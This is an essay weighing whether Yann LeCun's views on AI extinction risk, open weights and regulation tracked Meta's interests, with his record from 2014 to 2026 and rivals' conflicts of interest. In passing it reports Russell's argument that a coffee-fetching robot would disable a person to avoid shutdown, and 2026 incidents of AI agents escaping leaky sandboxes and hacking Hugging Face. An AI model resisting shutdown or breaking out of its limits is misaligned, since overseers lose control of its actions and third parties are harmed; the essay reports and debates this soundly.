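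Tegmark recommended this paper to a journalist in 2023. According to Jacobin's *Big Tech Is Taking Cues From Big Tobacco’s Playbook*, he likened the situation to the film *Don't Look Up*, in which experts praise the benefits of a comet that is about to hit the Earth. The paper supports him less than his recommendation suggests, because Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove any intention to influence academics, and they did not test whether professors with ties reached different conclusions from those without. Hinton, who is on Tegmark's side of the dispute, also had such ties, having worked for Google for a decade.

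Two more recent studies suggest how industry might influence research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49 per cent of the research it covered had authors or funding with industry ties. These ties were most common in work on how users share misinformation and rare in work on the platforms' own design, where a company such as Meta would be most open to blame. Industry money may therefore influence which questions researchers ask more than how they answer them. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that other researchers cite papers funded by big technology companies more often, and that these papers rely more on recent work and on a narrower range of sources. Neither study measured whether working for an AI company changes a scientist's view of extinction risk.

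*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticised an article on AI policy because five of its seventeen authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research, had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) urged journalists to ask scientists routinely about industry funding. LeCun more than met this standard of disclosure, since his audiences nearly always knew that he worked for Meta. Disclosure lets listeners discount a speaker's claims, but they still have to judge by how much.

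### The charge against the rival laboratories

LeCun has continued to accuse his rivals of self-interest since leaving Meta. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a post of 22 November 2026 in which LeCun wrote that "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers", so that governments would outlaw open models and Amodei would stay in control. Because open models take customers from Anthropic, Amodei has a conflict of interest as plain as LeCun's was. If listeners discount LeCun's reassurance to 0.61, they should treat Amodei's warnings in the same way.

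LeCun's claim that Amodei warns of danger *in order to* ban open models needs more evidence than that. The Chinese news site 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) revisited GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first withheld as too dangerous in February 2019, when Amodei was the company's vice president of research. Researchers at Cornell later rated the credibility of the model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for the full version and 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public. This is good evidence that the warning was exaggerated, but little evidence of Amodei's motive. Anthropic did not yet exist and OpenAI was not yet selling access to language models, so Amodei was worried about open release before he had his present stake in it. LeCun can likewise say that he believed in openness before he had his present stake in it.

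Amodei's stated policy does not match the accusation either. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, reported that Amodei opposes a ban but wants mandatory safety tests, controls on chip exports and action against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). His denial is self-serving, and Anthropic would gain from some of these measures. Curbs on distillation, for example, would make its models harder to copy. The tests would apply to closed models too, but they could be harder on open ones because a developer cannot recall an open model once a fault appears.

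A broader version of LeCun's charge is that talk of extinction benefits the whole industry. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argued that such talk drew politicians' attention away from discrimination, deepfakes and other present harms, just as the EU was negotiating rules on them. He noted that none of the executives who signed the March 2023 pause letter observed the pause. He also conceded that other industries did the opposite. Tobacco companies cast doubt on the evidence against them, and even the nuclear industry always played down its dangers. That history is a reason to expect a company with a dangerous product to call it safe.

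Most leaders of large technology companies have played down fears about AI. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea overhyped in 2018. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has compared AI to a microwave oven. If fear of extinction were generally good for business, more of them would have encouraged it.

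This does not clear the specialised laboratories of suspicion, and LeCun mainly had them in mind. Their leaders do warn of extinction, but that could be because the laboratories were founded by people who worried about AI. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when he had a valuable company to protect, he was saying he did not think everyone would go extinct. A sceptic could answer that such warnings helped OpenAI attract staff and money when it was small and became a nuisance later. But LeCun's theory is about regulation, and if it were right, Altman should have grown more alarmed as lawmakers began to write rules. OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, the California bill that threatened Meta's open models, although a company trying to outlaw its open competitors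 should have welcomed it.

A company's actions are better evidence than its leaders' statements when those actions go against its commercial interests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Reuters reported that same September that OpenAI had shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which had fallen short in alignment tests. Both decisions lost OpenAI time against its rivals and neither restricted open models, so they are hard to explain as attempts at regulatory capture. They are weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction, since a company would also want to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment from a model that deceives its users.

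### Safety advocates and their donors

LeCun extends the charge to people who have no AI product to sell. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and careers and counts AI among the gravest dangers. He has a point, because an interest need not be financial. Someone whose job, friends and reputation all depend on AI being dangerous would find it hard to conclude that it is not. Alvin Goldman thought a bias shared by a whole research community was more serious than an individual's financial interest, because outsiders find it harder to detect. Listeners should give such a community's warnings less weight, but as with LeCun's claims, a reason to doubt them is not evidence that the opposite is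 true.

LeCun's accusations against Amodei are also hard to reconcile. In the same interview he called Amodei "completely deluded" and described talk of AI killing everyone as "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". If so, Amodei believes what he says, and saying it hurts his company. Seven weeks later LeCun accused him of exaggerating the danger to stay in control. The accusations could all be true if alarm puts off customers but persuades regulators, and if Amodei has sincerely talked himself into a belief that suits him. But that would be motivated reasoning, which is also the most plausible form of the charge that critics make against LeCun.

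Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also has interests that could bias it. Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, and its largest donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Buterin had no AI company that would obviously gain from a pause. Musk's donation raises more doubt, because he was setting up xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, when he signed the institute's letter in March 2023. A six-month halt to rivals' most advanced work would have helped xAI catch up. But Musk had donated eight years earlier, and had been warning about AI since before then. Tegmark also has an interest that doesn't depend on any donor, since an institute that campaigns against extinction would lose much of its purpose if the risk proved negligible. His word on the size of the risk should therefore carry less weight too, but his arguments, like LeCun's, should be judged on their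 merits.

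## What his record before, during and after Meta shows

LeCun's career offers an imperfect test of whether his views followed Meta's interests or were his own. Meta's interest in his three claims changed several times while he was speaking about AI in public, and if his views followed that interest, they should have shifted with it. Before 2023 the company had less at stake. It had released language models for research, such as Galactica, but its business strategy did not yet depend on giving them away, and no major legislature was debating rules based on extinction risk. Meta's interest then changed three times.

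| What changed | What LeCun should have done if he followed his employer's interest |
|---|---|
| 2023: Meta starts giving Llama away, and lawmakers take up extinction risk | Become more dismissive of extinction, start defending open weights and oppose rules on developers |
| 2025: Meta grows wary of open release | Cool on open weights |
| Late 2025: he leaves Meta | Soften on all three claims |

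If LeCun's views stayed the same before, during and after his time at Meta, that would suggest Meta didn't change his mind, but the company could still have chosen him because he already agreed with it.

### Before Llama

The best evidence would be a statement about extinction from before Facebook hired him in December 2013, but nobody in the dispute has produced one. His record on openness predates that job. He and Léon Bottou had maintained Lush, a free programming system for machine learning, and his NYU laboratory later did most of its research with Torch, its free successor. In May 2014 he promised on Reddit that Facebook would contribute to the public version of Torch, according to FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. He added that Facebook, NYU and Google each had code for faster training that was not all public yet, so he did not insist on sharing everything at once.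 In 2016 he was blunter about research, writing on Quora that "If you can't publish, it's not research", according to City AM's *Phew! Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat*.

He was less dismissive of extinction risk in 2014 than he later became. When someone asked him about Yudkowsky's work on the subject in the same Reddit session, he said that machines intelligent enough to pose an existential risk were still very far off, which left time to prepare. But he called the risk "a problem we have to take very seriously", as people had done with biotechnology and nuclear technology. By 2016 he thought AI would not become an existential threat. He did not call it impossible, but said "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen".

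He was also willing to discuss the problem with people who feared it. In January 2017 he spoke at a conference organised by Tegmark's Future of Life Institute (2017) and joined Hassabis and Bengio on a panel about how to make future AI systems do what people want without malfunctioning. That April, Castellanos (2017) reported in *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away* that he thought human-level machines were still decades off.

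LeCun set out his full argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 Scientific American article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because both helped our primate ancestors to reproduce. In their view, AI systems lack the survival instinct that natural selection gave animals, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They also predicted that people would almost certainly turn AI into weapons, and warned of lost jobs and greater inequality.

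Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objected on Facebook that a machine can be dangerous without a survival instinct. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, but the robot can press a button that disables that person. The robot cannot fetch coffee while it is off, so pressing the button earns it more reward on average. Russell presented this as a simple mathematical result that holds however small the chance of being switched off.

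LeCun replied that he understood the argument, but it mattered only if designers were brilliant enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it such a goal without safeguards. He said they could add terms to the objective and correct it when it caused trouble. If that failed, they could build a second machine solely to stop the first, and he expected the specialised machine to win if the two had similar computing power. Bengio, the moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. If Bengio was right, they disagreed partly about how much risk is acceptable, and technical evidence would not settle that.

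LeCun also used Facebook in this debate as an example of people correcting a bad objective, saying that the company had stopped maximising clicks and later stopped maximising time spent in the app. Russell answered that Facebook had therefore given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which was the mistake LeCun had said only very stupid designers would make. Russell had the stronger argument here, and the exchange is the clearest sign in the early record that LeCun viewed his employer's conduct charitably.

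### While Meta gave its models away

LeCun had already made most of his 2023 and 2024 arguments about extinction in 2019. In that year's Facebook debate, he told Bengio that they were arguing about the sex of angels, a phrase he used again with Tegmark in April 2023. He also argued that society already controls superhuman entities such as corporations through law, the argument that Yudkowsky later attacked. He cited orangutans as intelligent animals with no drive to dominate, and did so again in a February 2024 interview with Perrigo. LeCun therefore did not invent his case against extinction risk to protect Llama.

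LeCun's tone hardened at a convenient time for Meta. He went from "not impossible" in 2016 to "preposterous" in June 2023, a month before Meta released Llama 2. But Kahn reported that LeCun first applied "preposterous" to one scenario, in which people accidentally create a superintelligence that escapes before they notice. LeCun had rejected that scenario in milder words since 2014, when he said that AI would not arrive "one day out of the blue". However, when Perrigo asked why he had called existential risk in general preposterous, he defended the broader claim.

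His position on openness changed more than his position on extinction. He had gone from supporting the sharing of papers and research software to supporting the sharing of capable language models' weights. This change coincided with the change in Meta's strategy, though by most accounts he was one of the people who pushed for that strategy. Open weights also made one of his old arguments harder to defend. His 2019 argument about a second, protective machine relied on the defenders having similar computing power. Perrigo pointed out that police and armies protect people because they have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if everyone could download powerful AI. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons and that guns were a much bigger danger to them than AI, but this does not explain why the defenders would win.

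There is too little early evidence to compare LeCun's views on regulation over time. In 2014 he said that societies would need guidelines and safety measures to prevent misuse of AI, and in 2019 he said that law is one way people correct bad objectives. Both remarks fit his later support for rules on products. Nobody was then proposing to license the training of large models, so he had no reason to give a view on it. By June 2023 he opposed such licensing and suspected its corporate supporters of wanting to suppress open competitors. Meta's influence is therefore hardest to rule out on regulation.

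### Meta's retreat and LeCun's departure

In July 2025, a year after publishing a letter praising open source, Zuckerberg published one on superintelligence. He wrote that it would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence lab, and kept the weights private. A scientist whose views followed Meta's interests would have had reason to become less supportive of open weights, and perhaps to speak of the dangers as more serious.

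LeCun told Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). According to *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026), he thought the company had become too concerned with short-term gains and with catching up with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026, he called it a fundamental flaw that American models were closed. He did not single out Meta, but the criticism now applied to its newest model too.

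Later that month LeCun gave a keynote at the United Nations Open Source Week in New York. *For Most of the World, Open-Source AI Is the Only Way Forward* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) described his plan for countries that cannot afford to build a leading model alone. Each country would digitise its own cultural material and train a shared model on it. The countries would exchange only the model's parameters, so none would have to hand over its data. LeCun has helped to start such an effort, called Project Tapestry, and believes it could eventually surpass the proprietary systems. His reason for the plan was still the concentration of power he had warned of in 2023.

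LeCun went on making the same case after Meta's interest in open weights weakened and then after his tie to Meta ended, which is the strongest result of the comparison.

His opposition to restrictions also continued after he left Meta. At VivaTech he attacked the US government for blocking foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models, and compared the block to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said. He was defending access to the closed products of a company whose chief executive, Amodei, he despises. Faisal reported that LeCun compared Amodei in November to the Ottoman rulers who, LeCun said, had banned printing in Arabic to keep control of dogma. LeCun applied the same principle whether it helped or hurt Anthropic, which is hard to explain by commercial loyalty.

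### The 2026 interviews on extinction

In an interview that *Fortune* published on 1 October 2026, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The phrase "zero concerns" refers to extinction in the headline, but in the article it refers to a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their limits. In July, for instance, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them, "were leaky and horribly designed". He called Amodei "deluded" in the same interview.

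In June 2023, LeCun told reporters that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. Three years later, he explained the July incidents by saying that leading laboratories did not understand cybersecurity and could not build a proper sandbox. The incidents weaken his assumption that developers will be careful, though they do not refute his earlier claim, because the agents did not have unlimited power and nobody died. He gave no sign of having become less confident.

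Speaking in Seoul on 12 October, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He opposed the slowdown in development that Amodei and Altman had been discussing. He argued that AI would improve gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system could suddenly appear and take control. He also returned to aviation, saying that with proper safety standards AI would be safer to develop than a jet aircraft. Apart from the aviation comparison, which was more confident than before, he could have said all of this in 2019.

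### Whether his mistakes favoured Meta

If Meta's interests steered LeCun's judgement, his mistakes should tend to favour the company. A useful case is his boldest forecast about LLMs, made in June 2023. As Kahn paraphrased it, developers would almost completely abandon LLMs within a few years in favour of better algorithms.

LLMs have kept improving. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in November 2026 that the best public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, succeeding half the time. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent that September on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, up from about 5 per cent for the best model in July 2025. In Seoul LeCun partly acknowledged the change, saying that AI merely reproduces accumulated human knowledge *except* in mathematics and software.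 By then he was also making a more cautious claim about LLMs. He told an audience in Paris in July that they were useful but would not lead to real intelligence. That claim is much harder to test than a prediction that people will stop using them.

The forecast looks like a mistake that went against Meta's interest, because Zuckerberg had just promised to put generative AI into every Meta product. But in June 2023 investors and reporters were also complaining that Meta had fallen behind in generative AI, and LeCun, as Meta's chief scientist, made that look less serious by calling the technology a passing fad. At the same event Meta presented I-JEPA, an image model that LeCun described as the first step towards his alternative to LLMs. Kahn saw Zuckerberg's announcement of it partly as an answer to those complaints. LeCun still held the same opinion in 2025, when Meta was spending heavily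 to catch up in LLMs and it had become a nuisance to the company. His own research programme explains his opinion better than Meta's needs do, since he had published his plan for a different kind of AI in 2022.

LeCun supported the method that developers use in the first stage of training an LLM. *Learning Abstractions* (2026), published in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, records him recalling that he had advocated this method, self-supervised learning, for many years. It trains a model by having it predict parts of its own data. He has also long been sceptical of grand claims. In 2014 he warned Reddit users not to be fooled by people who claimed to have solved general intelligence, and advised asking for their error rates on standard tests. He was then criticising small companies that had nothing to do with Facebook's regulation.

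His other mistakes were mostly on the reassuring side. He underestimated Hinton's and Bengio's worries in April 2023, and he overestimated how well laboratories would contain their systems. Both errors suited a company that wanted light regulation. But he was still making reassuring judgements in October 2026, when Meta no longer paid him, so a general confidence in engineers explains the errors at least as well as Meta's interests do.

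One change in his reasoning is more suspicious than any of these forecasts. In 2023 he agreed with people who said LLMs were unsafe, because developers could not reliably control them and users might easily get around any guardrails. His reassurance was that LLMs were "not the future". They have so far turned out to be the future, so that argument should have left him more worried. In Seoul he said instead that developers can fine-tune LLMs, or train them further, to not give dangerous answers. The two statements are compatible if fine-tuning works on ordinary users and fails against determined ones. Even so, he replaced a premise that had failed and kept the conclusion, which is what motivated reasoning tends to look like, though Meta can hardly have been the motive by then.

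### Other reasons for his consistency

LeCun could have kept saying the same things after leaving Meta even if the company had influenced him. All his known statements on extinction from before 2026, including the 2019 article, date from his years on its payroll, and so does his gradual move from "very seriously" in 2014 to scorn in 2019. Years among colleagues who believed in Facebook's good intentions could have encouraged that move, as could irritation with newspaper stories about killer robots. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of Yudkowsky's institute, quoted an early remark in which LeCun said that any risk of an "AI apocalypse" was at least a few decades away. Muehlhauser agreed about the timing but not about whether to start preparing, and they could have disagreed about that without any commercial motive.

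Public commitment also makes people slow to change their minds. By late 2025 LeCun had spent years ridiculing fears of extinction in front of a large audience and had broken with Hinton and Bengio over them. Admitting an error would have hurt his pride and reputation whether or not Meta paid him.

LeCun also had a new conflict of interest after leaving Meta. In December 2025 he co-founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris and became its executive chairman. The company is building world models, AI systems that predict how actions will affect the physical world so that machines can plan. It raised about $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. It does not expect to sell a product for around five years, so until then it depends on investors who believe that LLMs will not be enough. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun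 calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, noted that he was warning rival laboratories of a "big bubble explosion" while promoting his own alternative.

AMI Labs gives LeCun a clear financial reason to call LLMs a dead end and to say that AI can be made safe by design. The company says its systems will plan sequences of actions while respecting safety guidelines. He held both opinions before the company existed, so this stake did not produce them, but listeners should now discount them as they once discounted his defence of Llama. His financial interest in the extinction debate is mixed. A legal slowdown would hurt AMI Labs, as it would have hurt Meta, but fear of LLMs in particular might help the company, because customers and governments would want a safer kind of system. An executive thinking only of AMI Labs would have made more of the danger from LLMs, but LeCun dismissed the July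 hacking as bad sandboxing and told his audience in Seoul that LLMs could be tuned to behave.

How much his consistency proves depends on how much more likely it was if his views were his own than if Meta had shaped them. Suppose, for illustration, that he had a 90 per cent chance of keeping his view of extinction after leaving Meta if it was his own, and a 60 per cent chance, because of pride and AMI Labs, if Meta had shaped it. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a reader who began undecided should put the chance that the view was his own at 60 per cent. The ratio should be higher for open weights, because Meta changed direction and he did not follow, although AMI Labs and Project Tapestry both follow the open model and give him new reasons to defend it.
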